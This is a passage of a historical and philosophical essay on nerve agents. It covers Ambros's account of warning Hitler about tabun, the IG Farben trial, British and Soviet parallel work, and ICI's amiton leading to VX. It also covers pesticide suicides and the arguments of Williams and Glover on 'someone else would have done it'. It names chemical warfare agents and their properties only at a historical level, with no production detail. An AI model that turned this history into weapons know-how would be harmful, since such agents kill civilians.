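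Kuhn's research was dual-use, like Schrader's, though it began with a weapon rather than an insecticide. Kuhn could have argued that his work was defensive, since knowing how a poison works helps doctors treat its victims, and Germany's own workers were being poisoned. But the army already had a large factory making tabun, and Kuhn had no reason to think that it would use his results only for medicine.

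Germany did not get soman into production before the war ended, so the discovery had no effect on the fighting. Kuhn could not claim credit for that.

### What Ambros said he told Hitler

Germany never used its tabun in battle. One well-known explanation comes from Ambros's testimony at his trial, given in answer to his own lawyer. In the transcript at Mazal Library, he described a meeting at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia on 15 May 1943, which ended with an hour's discussion of poison gas. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and a colleague spoke first. Ambros then presented a table comparing what the General Staff wanted with production and stocks. Hitler was disappointed and asked what the other side was doing.

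Ambros replied that some countries had better supplies of raw materials and could perhaps make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler accepted this, but said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros disagreed: "I have justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad." He told Hitler that tabun had appeared in print in 1902 and that sarin was in patents. He warned that if Germany used these gases, other countries would soon copy them and make far more.

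Ambros went on to say that supporters of gas warfare tried again in August 1944. He named them as Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, three of the most powerful men in the Nazi Party. According to Ambros, Speer called him in, both men took the same view as before, and the attempt failed. Ambros thought that Hitler himself had not wanted to use gas. PHDN, a website on the history of the Holocaust, reproduces this evidence.

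Ambros had good reason to tell the story this way, because it made him one of the men who had prevented a gas war. Von Hippel repeats the exchange about tabun but cites the same trial record, so his version is not independent support. Hebert was careful to write only that Ambros "may be credited with having participated in dissuading Hitler". Wirth's false statement, made in the same city in the year this trial began, is a reason for similar caution.

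Some of the account is still plausible. Ambros did not claim to have made a moral stand. When his lawyer asked whether he had told the supporters of gas warfare that he was against it, he answered only that he did not know them. His warning also matched what German planners had believed for years. In April 1939, before the war began, Carl Krauch, the IG Farben manager who planned chemical production for Hermann Göring, reported that Britain and France already had more capacity for explosives and poison gas than Germany was aiming for.

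Ambros was partly right about the published chemistry, since Lange and von Krueger's paper and IG Farben's British patent described relatives of tabun, though not tabun itself. British chemists were studying related compounds, but the Allies had no nerve agents in their arsenals, so Ambros was wrong about the weapon and Hitler was right about the German monopoly.

The Allies had also recently missed a chance to learn of it. On 11 May 1943, four days before the meeting, Allied troops in Tunisia captured a German chemist who described a colourless, nearly odourless gas that could kill in less than 15 minutes. His interrogators believed him and sent London a ten-page report, but intelligence officials there doubted it and did nothing, according to Distillations, which draws on Tucker's book.

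Von Hippel suggests that Ambros may have been mistaken because American journals had stopped publishing certain research, which could have led German chemists to conclude that the United States was hiding work on nerve agents. The censors were in fact holding back papers on DDT, an insecticide from a different chemical family that the Germans already knew about. Ambros did not mention the journals in his account of what he told Hitler, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the censorship of DDT research helped protect the Allies from nerve agents, which they did not know existed.

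Weapons makers often justify making more weapons by saying that the other side has them too. By his own account, Ambros used the same belief about the Allies to argue against using tabun, although he went on managing the company that made it. Accurate intelligence about the Allies would have removed one of Hitler's reasons for not using tabun.

### Other reasons for holding back

The Allies could retaliate without nerve agents. On 10 May 1942 Churchill warned in a broadcast that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use its air power to attack military targets in Germany with gas "on the largest possible scale". Roosevelt made a similar threat in June 1943. Germany replied to Churchill with a boast that its industry was far better equipped for gas war than Britain's, the opposite of what Ambros says he told Hitler a year later.

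The Allies had weapons ready to carry out the threat. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari blew up an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas injured at least 617 servicemen and killed 83 of them.

A British gas attack temporarily blinded Hitler in October 1918, and both Distillations and von Hippel count this among his reasons for not using nerve agents. Pruitt replies that little or no solid evidence links that experience to Hitler's decisions a generation later. Hitler's government murdered people in gas chambers on an enormous scale, so he had no general objection to poison gas. He could still have felt differently about using it in battle, but that is speculation.

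There were military reasons too, and they changed as the war went on. In the early campaigns German infantry followed close behind the tanks and bombers, and gas would have contaminated the ground they had to cross. Later, Allied bombing disrupted factories and transport, and German experts concluded that gas would add little to the damage and terror caused by the flying bombs and rockets (V-weapons) launched at Britain.

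Fear of retaliation is the strongest of these explanations because there is public evidence for it from the time, and it holds even if Ambros invented the whole conversation. It also makes his story easier to believe, since an enemy with its own tabun would have been even more dangerous to provoke. Several causes may well have each been enough to produce the decision, in which case Ambros's mistake changed nothing. The mistake could have mattered most in 1943. Distillations reports that Hitler came close to approving the use of nerve agents after the defeat at Stalingrad that winter, and one more warning might have dissuaded him.

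### What the IG Farben trial judged

The IG Farben trial ended in July 1948. The judges convicted 13 of the 23 managers who stood trial to the end and acquitted the other 10, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Neither Schrader nor Kuhn was a defendant.

The charge headed "Poison Gas" concerned Zyklon B, not tabun. Zyklon B was an insecticide that the SS used to murder prisoners, sold by a company in which IG Farben held 42.5 per cent. The judges found no proof that the defendants knew about this use, and acquitted them. The judges also acquitted the defendants of supplying drugs for criminal medical experiments, which involved typhus rather than nerve agents.

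The charge of preparing and waging aggressive war included work on chemical weapons. The US Military Tribunal Nuremberg acquitted everyone on this charge. Its judges held that the defendants had been followers, not leaders, and that convicting them would leave no clear place to stop, because a farmer who grew more food for the army or a housewife who saved fat for munitions would be guilty as well. This reasoning has a similar effect to the replaceability defence, but it depends on how many people had helped, not on whether somebody else would have taken a defendant's place.

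No defendant was convicted simply for making a nerve agent. The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas, and Germany had not used tabun in battle.

The judges convicted Ambros and four others of using slave labour at the synthetic rubber and fuel plant that IG Farben built next to Auschwitz, partly because the camp could supply workers. They sentenced Ambros to eight years, and he was free by 1951. They dismissed all the other slave-labour charges, according to the summary at Mazal Library, so nobody was convicted at this trial for the treatment of the prisoners at Dyhernfurth.

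The defendants pleaded necessity, arguing that the Nazi state had left them no choice. The majority accepted that an IG Farben director who refused to meet production targets or use forced labour would have faced "prompt and drastic retaliation". But the plea failed for anyone who had acted on his own initiative or gone beyond what the state required, which is why it failed for Ambros. Hebert dissented, holding that the company had cooperated willingly and that all the defendants on its managing board were guilty.

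### Schrader, Ambros and Kuhn

The tribunal's rule on necessity distinguishes what the state demanded of a man from what he added himself. It is also useful for comparing the three men's work on nerve agents, although the judges never applied it to that work.

By this test, Schrader has an excuse for reporting tabun, because the law required it, but not for going on to find sarin. Unlike Ambros, he did not run the factory or control its workforce.

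Ambros knew more than either of the others. He had figures for requirements, output and stocks, he feared a disaster at the plant, and he managed the company that ran it. He also had some room to refuse, since by his own account IG Farben declined to make gas in its own works and the government accepted this. The army got its factory anyway, which suggests that the refusal protected the firm's reputation and finances more than it protected anyone from gas. There is no sign that Ambros tried to use the firm's bargaining power to keep prisoners out of Dyhernfurth.

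Kuhn did the least harm of the three, but he had less excuse than Schrader. Tabun was already only a weapon when he began, so he did not have to foresee a military use. With his scientific reputation and his own institute, he could have kept to other research more easily than a company chemist could. It is unclear how hard the army pressed him. A threat would count in his favour, but the accounts of his work describe only a request for help.

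Ambros bears the most responsibility, because he knew the most and had real authority over the factory. He is also the only one of the three who could plausibly say "better me than somebody worse". If his story of May 1943 is true, a keener adviser might have told Hitler that the monopoly was real. That would count in his favour for what he said at one meeting, but it would not excuse building the factory or using prisoners to run it.

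## Parallel discoveries and a second insecticide that became a weapon, 1941–1970s

Ambros was wrong when he told Hitler that the Allies had tabun, but right that chemists abroad knew about related compounds. Their progress without Schrader is the best historical evidence on whether somebody else would have found the nerve agents.

### British work from Lange's paper

In 1941 Bernard Saunders, a Cambridge chemist doing secret research for the British government, took up the compounds that Lange and von Krueger had described nine years earlier. Saunders saw their few lines about blurred vision and difficult breathing as a lead on a possible war gas. *Découverte des anticholinestérasiques*, an article in the French pharmacists' newspaper Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, credits Saunders with better methods for making this group of organophosphates, and the physiologist Edgar Adrian with working out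 how one of Lange's compounds acts on the body.

In Germany, according to the same article, a researcher named Gross had shown in 1939 that tabun and its relatives block cholinesterase. Groups on opposite sides of the war therefore reached the same explanation of the poisoning within a few years of each other, and neither could read the other's results. This was a multiple discovery of how the compounds work, not of the nerve agents themselves.

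Saunders did not find tabun or sarin. The British had the 1932 paper, government money and the urgency of war, but in 1945 they still had no nerve agent to match Germany's. A few years of work by a small group is a limited test of whether others would have found these agents, and Saunders might have done so with more time or staff. Still, reading Lange and von Krueger was not enough to lead a good chemist straight to tabun.

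The world's gas warfare laboratories had done no better. *Russian Chemical Warfare*, a postwar British report by the Joint Scientific and Joint Technical Intelligence Committees, states that all the major powers had looked for new agents since 1918 but made no very substantial progress until 1937, when "a chance discovery in Germany" produced the nerve gases. British officials had a motive to credit chance, since they had failed to notice the German success for eight years. The discovery was also less accidental than they implied, because IG Farben was testing large numbers of new compounds and was likely to come across some very poisonous ones. But neither point easily explains why the people who most wanted a better war gas failed to find the nerve gases for nearly twenty years.

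### Kabachnik and Soviet sarin

Martin Kabachnik, a chemist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, sometimes gets credit for making sarin in 1944 without knowing of the German work. If that were true, it would greatly strengthen the replaceability defence, because two chemists would have discovered the same nerve agent within six years.

Kabachnik had probably made sarin by 1946. He won the Stalin Prize that year, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Martin Izrailovich Kabachnik*, and Fedorov (1994), in *Chemical Weapons in Russia*, gives sarin as the reason. But Fedorov also writes that Soviet work on the most toxic organophosphates began in earnest in 1943 and was "based on Western data". He does not date Kabachnik's synthesis, so 1944 is possible but unconfirmed.

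Fedorov does not explain what the Western data were. No British or American laboratory had sarin in 1943, so information about it would have had to come from Germany, through spies, prisoners or captured papers. Anyone could read about the wider family of compounds in Lange and von Krueger's paper or IG Farben's British patent. Kabachnik was copying if Soviet chemists had German secrets, but if they had only the published work, he was about as independent of Schrader as Saunders was, and got further than Saunders.

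Fedorov, an academic chemist and critic of the Soviet programme, never worked on it, and much of the archive was still secret in 1994. Kabachnik's biography on the website of INEOS RAS, the Moscow institute where he ran a laboratory from 1954, mentions the state prizes but not sarin.

Soviet chemists could have discovered sarin independently. Alexander Arbuzov had been studying organic phosphorus compounds in Russia since the start of the century. According to *Академик А. Е. Арбузов* (1997), a tribute in a chemistry journal, the world had only two large laboratories in this field until Schrader and other German chemists published their results after the war. Fedorov adds that a prewar Soviet book describes a close counterpart of tabun. Describing a substance is much easier than realising what it could do, and nobody seems to have followed this one up, just as nobody followed up de Clermont's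 compound in the 1850s.

Whatever Kabachnik had achieved, it did not reach the army in time for the war. Soviet wartime stocks consisted of the same gases as in the First World War, according to *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019) by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Fedorov's list of Soviet prizes includes another for sarin and soman, awarded in 1960 to a group of chemists and engineers, which suggests that large-scale production took more than a decade to arrange.

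### What the Allies found in 1945

Near the end of the war, Allied troops found German munitions filled with tabun. Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer used British government files to study what followed. Their account appears in Tucker's *Double-Edged Innovations* (2010), a collection on dual-use technology.

The shells went to Porton Down, the British chemical warfare establishment in Wiltshire. Its staff saw at once that the German agents were a major development, and in a January 1947 report they concluded that nerve gases had made the older lethal gases obsolete, except for very special purposes. Britain kept substantial stocks of German nerve agents until it could make its own. According to intelligence reports, the Soviet Union had dismantled one of the German factories and rebuilt it in Stalingrad, and Fedorov confirms that the Soviet army held captured tabun.

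The British government was short of money and losing interest in gas as it turned to the atomic bomb. McLeish and Balmer think that the German agents that came out of Schrader's research gave Porton a new mission and probably saved it from closure. The laboratory went on to look for deadlier agents.

After 1945 every government with a serious chemical weapons programme knew that nerve agents existed, so none could discover them independently. That leaves only a few years in which anyone else could have shown that Schrader was replaceable.

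| Country | Year | Starting point | Independence from Schrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1936–1938 | Insecticide research at IG Farben | The original discovery of tabun and sarin |
| Britain | From 1941 | Lange and von Krueger's 1932 paper | High, but it did not produce tabun or sarin |
| Soviet Union | 1943–1946 | Unspecified "Western data" | Doubtful, though it did produce sarin |
| Britain and the United States | 1945 | Captured German munitions | None |

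### Porton Down asks industry for poisons

By 1950 Porton's chemists were running out of ideas. They had made some new agents comparable to the German ones, but in February 1952 the government's Chemical Defence Advisory Board concluded that further changes to the known nerve gases were unlikely to yield much. A. E. Childs, who directed chemical defence research at the Ministry of Supply, complained that success depended "largely on a stroke of luck". Chemists could not yet predict how poisonous a compound would be, so they had to make and test each one.

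In November 1950 the board discussed what to do. Its chairman, the chemist Alexander Todd, doubted that university researchers would join a speculative search for poisons, and advised watching the scientific literature. Another member wondered whether industry might submit likely compounds for testing. In January 1951 Childs wrote to the chemical manufacturers' trade association, which agreed to pass the request to its members but warned him that British firms had rejected a similar scheme two years earlier. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the largest of them, had been especially doubtful. The request produced little of interest.

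The ministry tried again in July 1953. It wrote directly to chemical and medical firms, 19 of them on one list, and the association contacted another 25. In the main letter, the ministry said it had to plan protection against any toxic material that might appear in war. Porton wanted new weapons as well as new gas masks, and McLeish and Balmer call the ministry's explanation "clearly disingenuous", unless the government counted its ability to retaliate as protection.

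Companies worried about their trade secrets, so the ministry had assigned each compound a code number. It told Porton what the substance was, but not which firm had sent it. This secrecy made it easier for a company to help, because its customers would never learn that its product had gone to Porton.

### Amiton

Many insecticide makers were meanwhile moving into organophosphates. In 1952 and 1953 at least three companies independently found a new group of them that worked well against insects and especially against mites. Discover's *VX Nerve Agent* names ICI and Sandoz, a Swiss firm that the magazine wrongly calls German. The third may have been Bayer, where Schrader was again developing insecticides. Swedish chemists worked on the same compounds, and Fedorov lists Sweden and the United States among the countries that developed weapons from them in the 1950s.

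This is the best example of multiple discovery in the history of nerve agents, but the companies were independent only of one another, not of Schrader. The tribute to Arbuzov describes the postwar publications of Schrader's group as setting off an avalanche of research in a field that had previously attracted a few enthusiasts. Schrader was therefore a large part of the reason that several firms started looking in the same place at the same time and made the same discovery. Their coincidence shows that somebody was going to find this group of compounds once organophosphate insecticides were a commercial success, but not that anybody would have found tabun in the 1930s.

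ICI's compound, amiton, came from Plant Protection Limited, a subsidiary at Yalding in Kent. Ranajit Ghosh, who worked there with J. F. Newman, probably made it in early 1952, although one reference book gives 1948. The company applied for a patent in November 1952 and began selling the insecticide as Tetram in 1954. Its makers claimed that it killed red spider mites and scale insects while largely sparing the insects that prey on them, an advantage in orchards.

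Amiton was also highly poisonous to people and passed easily through the skin. There were no accidents during the trials, but ICI decided that it was too dangerous for farm work and withdrew it in about 1958. ICI had sold amiton for about four years, the last three after it had disclosed the compound in a patent, whereas IG Farben never sold tabun.

### How amiton reached the military

Porton received amiton, or something almost identical to it, between 1951 and 1953, most likely in late 1952 or early 1953. The surviving files do not show whether ICI sent it before or after applying for the patent, or who at the company decided to send it. McLeish and Balmer can say only that Plant Protection passed on a compound that the ministry numbered C11, and that Porton's chemists later realised it had the same structure as amiton. In July 1953 a ministry official privately thanked ICI for its last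 contribution, which he said was now "well within the barbed wire fence" and receiving much attention.

The board was excited. Ewart Jones, a chemist from Manchester University, called it "an entirely new lead in the nerve gas field". Porton gave amiton the military name VG, the V apparently standing for "venomous", and its chemists then studied a close relative, VE. It is unclear whether Porton discovered VE itself or got it from Plant Protection, where Ghosh applied for a patent on it in June 1955. If both found it independently, that would be another multiple discovery, again by people who started from the same compound.

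ICI had more freedom than IG Farben. A dictatorship's decree required IG Farben to report tabun, but the British ministry only asked for help, and several companies sent it nothing useful and were not punished. ICI also had less excuse for ignorance than most. Its founding companies had made poison gas for the government in the First World War, and in 1937 the government asked ICI to build and run new factories for chemical munitions. By Heather Douglas's test, ICI foresaw the military use rather than merely failing to notice it.

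ICI's best defence is that Britain needed the weapon. In 1953 British officials believed that the Soviet Union had a nerve agent factory, and ICI's managers could reasonably have thought that Britain should not fall behind. If that justifies the work, it does so whether or not another firm would have helped.

The replaceability defence is still fairly strong for ICI. The full patent appeared in October 1955, and Todd had told everyone at Porton to watch the literature. In April 1957 *Nature* reported the new insecticide and its high toxicity to humans. If ICI had kept quiet, Porton would probably have learned of amiton from print two or three years later than it did. Sandoz's work might have supplied the same clue. ICI's cooperation brought the V agents forward by about two or three years, in a period when nobody used nerve agents in war.

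Other companies' replies to a further appeal in 1957 make the outcome look less automatic. The research director of Fisons Pest Control wrote that his chemists occasionally found compounds exceptionally toxic to mammals, but "this is the signal for doing no further work". Shell had nothing to offer because its chemists chose starting structures they expected to be safe for mammals. Glaxo replied that it very rarely made anything so poisonous. One firm tested compounds only by feeding them to rats, so it would have missed a substance that was dangerous mainly through the skin.

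A company that abandons a compound as soon as it proves dangerous may never learn how dangerous it is. A dangerous compound from the insecticide industry became a weapon only when a firm developed it further than usual, a government was asking for such compounds, and somebody passed it on. McLeish and Balmer conclude that it was "not preordained" that amiton would become a nerve gas. They are right about amiton, but some compound in the same group would probably have become one, because at least three firms were working in the field and the military was writing to dozens of others.

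### From amiton to VX

In May 1954 the British government passed its information on amiton and VE to the American and Canadian chemical weapons laboratories. Porton's chemists eventually made more than 200 related compounds and thought the Americans had probably examined more.

In July 1956 the British Cabinet's Defence Committee, looking for savings, cancelled plans to produce nerve agents on a large scale and decided to destroy the remaining stocks. By that time American military chemists had about 50 V agents to choose from, and in February 1957 the US Army picked VX for mass production.

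Military chemists therefore developed VX from an insecticide. Popular accounts often shorten the story. The Open University's *What are nerve agents and what do they do*, for instance, says that ICI made VX itself in 1952 and passed it to Porton. ICI's actual contribution was the lead compound that weapons chemists in two countries developed.

The British decision of 1956 had little effect on the spread of the V agents, because Britain had already shared what it knew. The Soviet Union and France had learned the secret by the late 1950s, and between 1960 and 1972 chemists in seven countries, including Sweden and West Germany, published work on V agents. When the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, the United States declared about 4,000 metric tons of VX, and Russia declared more than 15,000 tons of a Soviet V agent. IG Farben was in a similar position in 1937, because a company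 that has handed over such a discovery cannot withdraw it by stopping its own work.

Porton also continued working on VX after the government had renounced it as a weapon. Discover, citing the historian Ulf Schmidt's book *Secret Science*, reports that the first trial of VX on a human took place there in 1958 without authorisation. In March 1968 VX escaped from an American proving ground in Utah and killed 6,000 sheep according to Discover, or more than 3,000 according to The Open University.

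### The 1994 answer about Nancekuke

From 1955 to 1958 a government works at Nancekuke in Cornwall made amiton for ICI. The works also made nerve agents for the armed forces. The Countess of Mar, a member of the House of Lords, had campaigned about organophosphates since a sheep dip damaged her health. In 1994 she asked the government how Nancekuke's amiton had differed from the insecticide that ICI sold, and why the works had produced it under the name VG.

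Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament, prints the reply by Graham Pearson, head of the government's chemical and biological defence establishment. Pearson wrote that ICI had paid for the work under a normal contract, that it was not part of the nerve gas programme, and that "Amiton was not known as VG". He explained that Nancekuke had the right skills and had spare capacity after the government abandoned offensive weapons in the late 1950s.

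The Cabinet's decision to abandon the weapons programme cannot have freed capacity at Nancekuke for the contract, which began in 1955, a year before that decision. Nancekuke may have had idle equipment then for some other reason.

Pearson's denial about the name also conflicts with the files, which show that Porton called amiton VG once it became a candidate weapon. His denial could be partly true if he meant only the batches that Nancekuke made for ICI, which the works may well have recorded under the commercial name. But the Countess had asked about the chemical itself, which had both names, and his letter would have left her thinking that the insecticide and the nerve agent were different chemicals.

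ICI's order was not necessarily a cover for weapons, as there is good evidence that the company sold amiton to growers. Under the general purpose criterion, amiton made for orchards is treated differently from amiton made for shells, even if the same equipment produces both. Pearson pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists amiton by name, so inspectors would have to check any production today. But ICI must have known how dangerous its insecticide was, because it hired a nerve agent works to make it, and it kept selling the product for about three more years.

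### The insecticides and their toll

Schrader spent the rest of his career on insecticides at Bayer. His best-known product was parathion, which he had first made in 1944 and which worked against a very wide range of pests. Firms in several countries were selling it by the end of the decade. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien credits him with more insecticides in the 1950s.

Organophosphates arrived when farmers needed them. The University of Birmingham's *Nerve gas* describes agricultural scientists working hard to raise crop yields after the war, and chemical companies expanded quickly to supply them. DDT, which was older, was becoming less effective against some insects, and in the 1960s and 1970s governments turned against it because it stays in soil and animals for years. Most organophosphates break down much faster, so they replaced DDT and its relatives on many farms. Farmers used them on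 cotton, fruit, rice and vegetables, and public health workers sprayed some of them against mosquitoes that carry malaria.

No careful estimate exists of how much organophosphates added to the world's food supply. Farmers adopted them together with fertilisers, irrigation and better seed, and would have used something else if organophosphates had not been available. The benefit was clearly large, but its size, like that of the harm, depends on what would have happened without them.

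Parathion killed many people who handled it, and in post-war Germany it became notorious as a means of murder and suicide. In 1950 American Cyanamid introduced malathion, an organophosphate that is far less poisonous to people, but parathion stayed on sale in some rich countries for another half-century. The European Union and the United States had both ended its use by the mid-2000s.

Most deaths from pesticides are suicides, according to the estimates given earlier. In 2020 Ayanthi Karunarathne and colleagues estimated that about 14 million people had killed themselves with pesticides since 1960. Organophosphates account for a large but uncertain share of that total, which also includes other pesticides such as the weedkiller paraquat. Many victims swallowed whatever was in the house, and a less poisonous product would have given them a better chance of surviving. Sri Lanka banned its most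 dangerous pesticides in stages from the 1980s, and its suicide rate fell by about 70 per cent between 1995 and 2015.

On any plausible count, pesticides have killed far more people than nerve agents have. This complicates the usual picture of Schrader as a chemist whose benign research others turned into weapons, because the pesticides were also deadly in ordinary use. The replaceability defence is also awkward for his admirers, because if another chemist would have found tabun, another would have found parathion too, and Schrader loses credit for the harvests as well as blame for the weapon.

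### Later uses of nerve agents

According to the encyclopedia article *Nerve agent*, Iraq became the first country to use nerve agents in war, against Iran from 1984 and then against Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin at Ghouta in 2013, according to the same article. By Tucker's count, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 19 people in sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. History Workshop recounts that in 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a later series of Soviet nerve agents, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia.

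### What depended on Schrader

Organophosphate insecticides would almost certainly have appeared without Schrader. Chemical firms were testing new compounds on insects, and the toxicity of organophosphates had been in print since 1932. If Schrader had never joined IG Farben, the company would have given his job to another chemist, who would probably have tested some of the same substances. Scientists would also have learned that organophosphates poison people by blocking cholinesterase, since British researchers worked this out without German help.

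Without Schrader, nerve agents would probably also have been discovered, but later. There is little evidence of an early rival. Saunders had not found tabun or sarin by 1945, Kabachnik may have depended on German information, and military laboratories had searched since 1918 without success. Several firms found the same group of compounds in the early 1950s, but their discoveries owed much to Schrader's own publications. A delay of five to fifteen years seems a fair guess. It would have been nearer five if another IG Farben chemist or a luckier Saunders had found a nerve agent during the war, and nearer fifteen if the discovery had depended on a slower-growing insecticide industry.

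The discovery of the V agents depended much less on any one person. By 1953 several companies had the relevant insecticides, three allied governments wanted new weapons, and everyone involved knew from the German example that an insecticide could become a weapon. Porton would probably still have got its lead without Ghosh, Newman and ICI, but at a different time.

Who discovered nerve agents first mattered most for the war. Because Schrader found tabun in 1936, the German army had a monopoly on nerve agents and a factory in operation by 1942. A ten-year delay would have put the discovery after the German surrender.

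An earlier discovery of sarin in Britain might not have been better. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study, "in cold blood", whether to drench Germany with poison gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate against British cities and because gas would achieve little that bombing could not. If Saunders had found sarin in 1942 and Porton had been able to make it, they might have advised differently.

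The defence that "it would only have come a little later" is weakest for the harm at Dyhernfurth. The prisoners who filled munitions there died in a factory that Germany built because it had tabun in 1939. If another chemist had found tabun in 1950 instead, that factory would not have existed, although the SS might have sent some of the prisoners to their deaths elsewhere.

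## Philosophers on "if I don't, someone else will", 1973–2026

After May 1937 the German army could have developed tabun without Schrader, but before then nobody else was likely to have given the army the compound. How much this affects his blame depends on whether contributing to a harm is wrong only if the harm would not have happened otherwise, as the defence assumes. Two of the works that shaped the modern argument about this premise used the example of a scientist offered a job in chemical weapons research.

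### George's job offer

Bernard Williams invented the character George for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism and Williams attacked it. Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness it produces overall. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare. George says he is opposed to such warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster. He is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

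Williams pairs George with Jim, a botanist who walks into a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers Jim the "privilege" of shooting one captive. If he accepts, the others will go free, and if he declines, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Under utilitarianism, George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams objects to the conclusion about George, and to how easily utilitarianism reaches both conclusions.

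Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. For a consequentialist, it makes no basic difference whether a person causes a bad outcome or fails to prevent someone else from causing it. Williams calls this "negative responsibility" and thinks it leaves something out. If Jim refuses, nineteen people die who need not have died, but Jim has not made Pedro shoot them. A captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying.

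Williams argues that a utilitarian cannot reach a more comfortable answer by counting George's guilty feelings or the bad example he would set. If taking the job has the best results, then by utilitarian standards guilt about it is irrational and should count for little or nothing. A utilitarian who counted every irrational discomfort would also have to count the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the sight of a harmless minority. The bad example would also count for little, because hardly anyone is watching George.

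Williams's own objection is about integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing chemical warfare can be one of them. The utilitarian treats George's commitment as one satisfaction among many, which the others can outweigh. Williams thinks it absurd to ask people to set aside such commitments because other people's plans have caused them to be outweighed. George's actions would no longer flow from his own convictions. Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim, though he denies that anyone could establish this just by asking the utilitarian's questions.

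Philosophers still disagree about what this objection is. On one recent reading, it is the psychological claim that people who truly accepted utilitarianism could not stay committed to anything, because they would have to be ready to drop any project whenever dropping it would do more good.

The integrity argument defends people who refuse. It explains why George may turn the job down even though his family would gain from it and his rival would do more harm. It applies much less to people who accept with a clear conscience, since they betray no commitment. The histories do not record any objection to chemical weapons by Schrader or Kuhn. Schrader's known commitment was to finding insecticides, and the laboratory at Elberfeld helped him pursue it. Williams's argument would have supported either man if he had refused, but it is hard to conclude from integrity alone that they were wrong to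 agree.

Williams also relies on a simpler and more directly relevant idea, that each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do ourselves. On this view, Schrader was responsible for the discovery of sarin in a way that he would not have been if an army chemist had discovered it later. Williams does not say how much blame follows from this.

Williams admits that examples like George's arbitrarily limit the available choices. The older chemist simply knows that the zealous rival will get the job, and nobody mentions any other work George could do. Real chemists are rarely so certain about who would replace them, and Schrader could have done ordinary insecticide work instead.

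### Beans, votes and thresholds

Jonathan Glover, a consequentialist, took the excuse more seriously. His 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" begins with a scientist working on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work otherwise. Glover observes that most of us would dismiss the same argument from a hired killer, but he thinks it is very hard to refute, particularly for those who judge acts by their consequences.

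People often confuse this argument with the weaker claim that an act makes only a *small* difference. Sometimes the difference only seems small. Saving one person can seem trivial beside the size of a famine, but saving a life in any other setting would seem important. In other cases the effect on each person really is tiny, and Glover distinguishes two ways this can happen. In an election, which has an absolute threshold, a candidate one vote short loses completely, and a vote that does not change who wins has no effect on the result. In a power shortage, by contrast, one household that leaves a heater on may lengthen everybody's power cut by a hundredth of a second. Nobody notices, but the loss is real and grows with each household that does the same.

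Glover's best-known example concerns the second type of case. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are sitting down to lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl. Each bowl holds 100 beans, so each bandit eats 100 beans and leaves one person hungry. A week later, the bandits plan another raid but begin to have moral doubts. At one bandit's suggestion, each of them this time takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can feel the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody. Yet each still leaves with 100 beans, and the whole village goes hungry again.

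Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts. Under what he calls the principle of divisibility, if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each accounts for a hundredth of it.

The bean example does not rebut the replaceable chemist's defence, however. If one bandit had stayed at home, each villager would have kept one bean, so each bandit made a difference of 100 beans. A chemist whose job somebody else would have filled can claim to have made no difference. The principle of divisibility does rebut a different excuse. Many of the people in Germany's gas programme could have said that one person's work was too small to matter among the work of so many, but unless somebody else would have stepped in, each of them moved the programme forward a little.

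Glover argues that asking "what if everybody did that?" does not refute a scientist who says that taking a weapons job makes no difference because someone else would take it. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question must describe the act with everything that affects its results. The question then becomes what would happen if all qualified scientists took weapons jobs that someone equally qualified would otherwise take. The research would go on as before, as the scientist claimed.

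He also does not think fairness settles the matter. Someone who leaves others to push a car uphill makes them push harder, but someone who stays at home on election day puts no extra burden on those who vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, replies that people who care about fairness think it wrong to leave one's part to others even if nobody is burdened. That reply has some force against weapons chemists, since a chemist who takes a job that others turned down on principle gets the salary because they refused.

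### Side effects and spirals

Glover's answer is to consider what else depends on the choice. A scientist who declines the job can look for more useful research, whereas another candidate may not care whether research is useful. The choice also affects colleagues. If a keen candidate takes the job, the disappointed ones only complain about the shortage of posts. But a scientist who refuses on principle does a little to make the work less respectable, and can criticise it later without looking like a hypocrite.

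Taking the job can also change the person who takes it. Glover imagines a scientist who accepts, intending to work as slowly as possible without being fired. The scientist would have to deceive colleagues every day, and a habit of deceit is hard to confine to work. The scientist may also come to feel a disgust that careful reasoning cannot remove, and so lose some of the self-respect that people need to behave well.

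Glover uses the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. When a small party loses votes, it looks less likely to win, so it loses more at the next election. Similarly, each scientist who joins a weapons programme makes joining seem more normal, and each refusal makes the next one easier. Nobody can say exactly where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow, but the possibility gives a consequentialist a reason to refuse even when someone else will certainly take the job.

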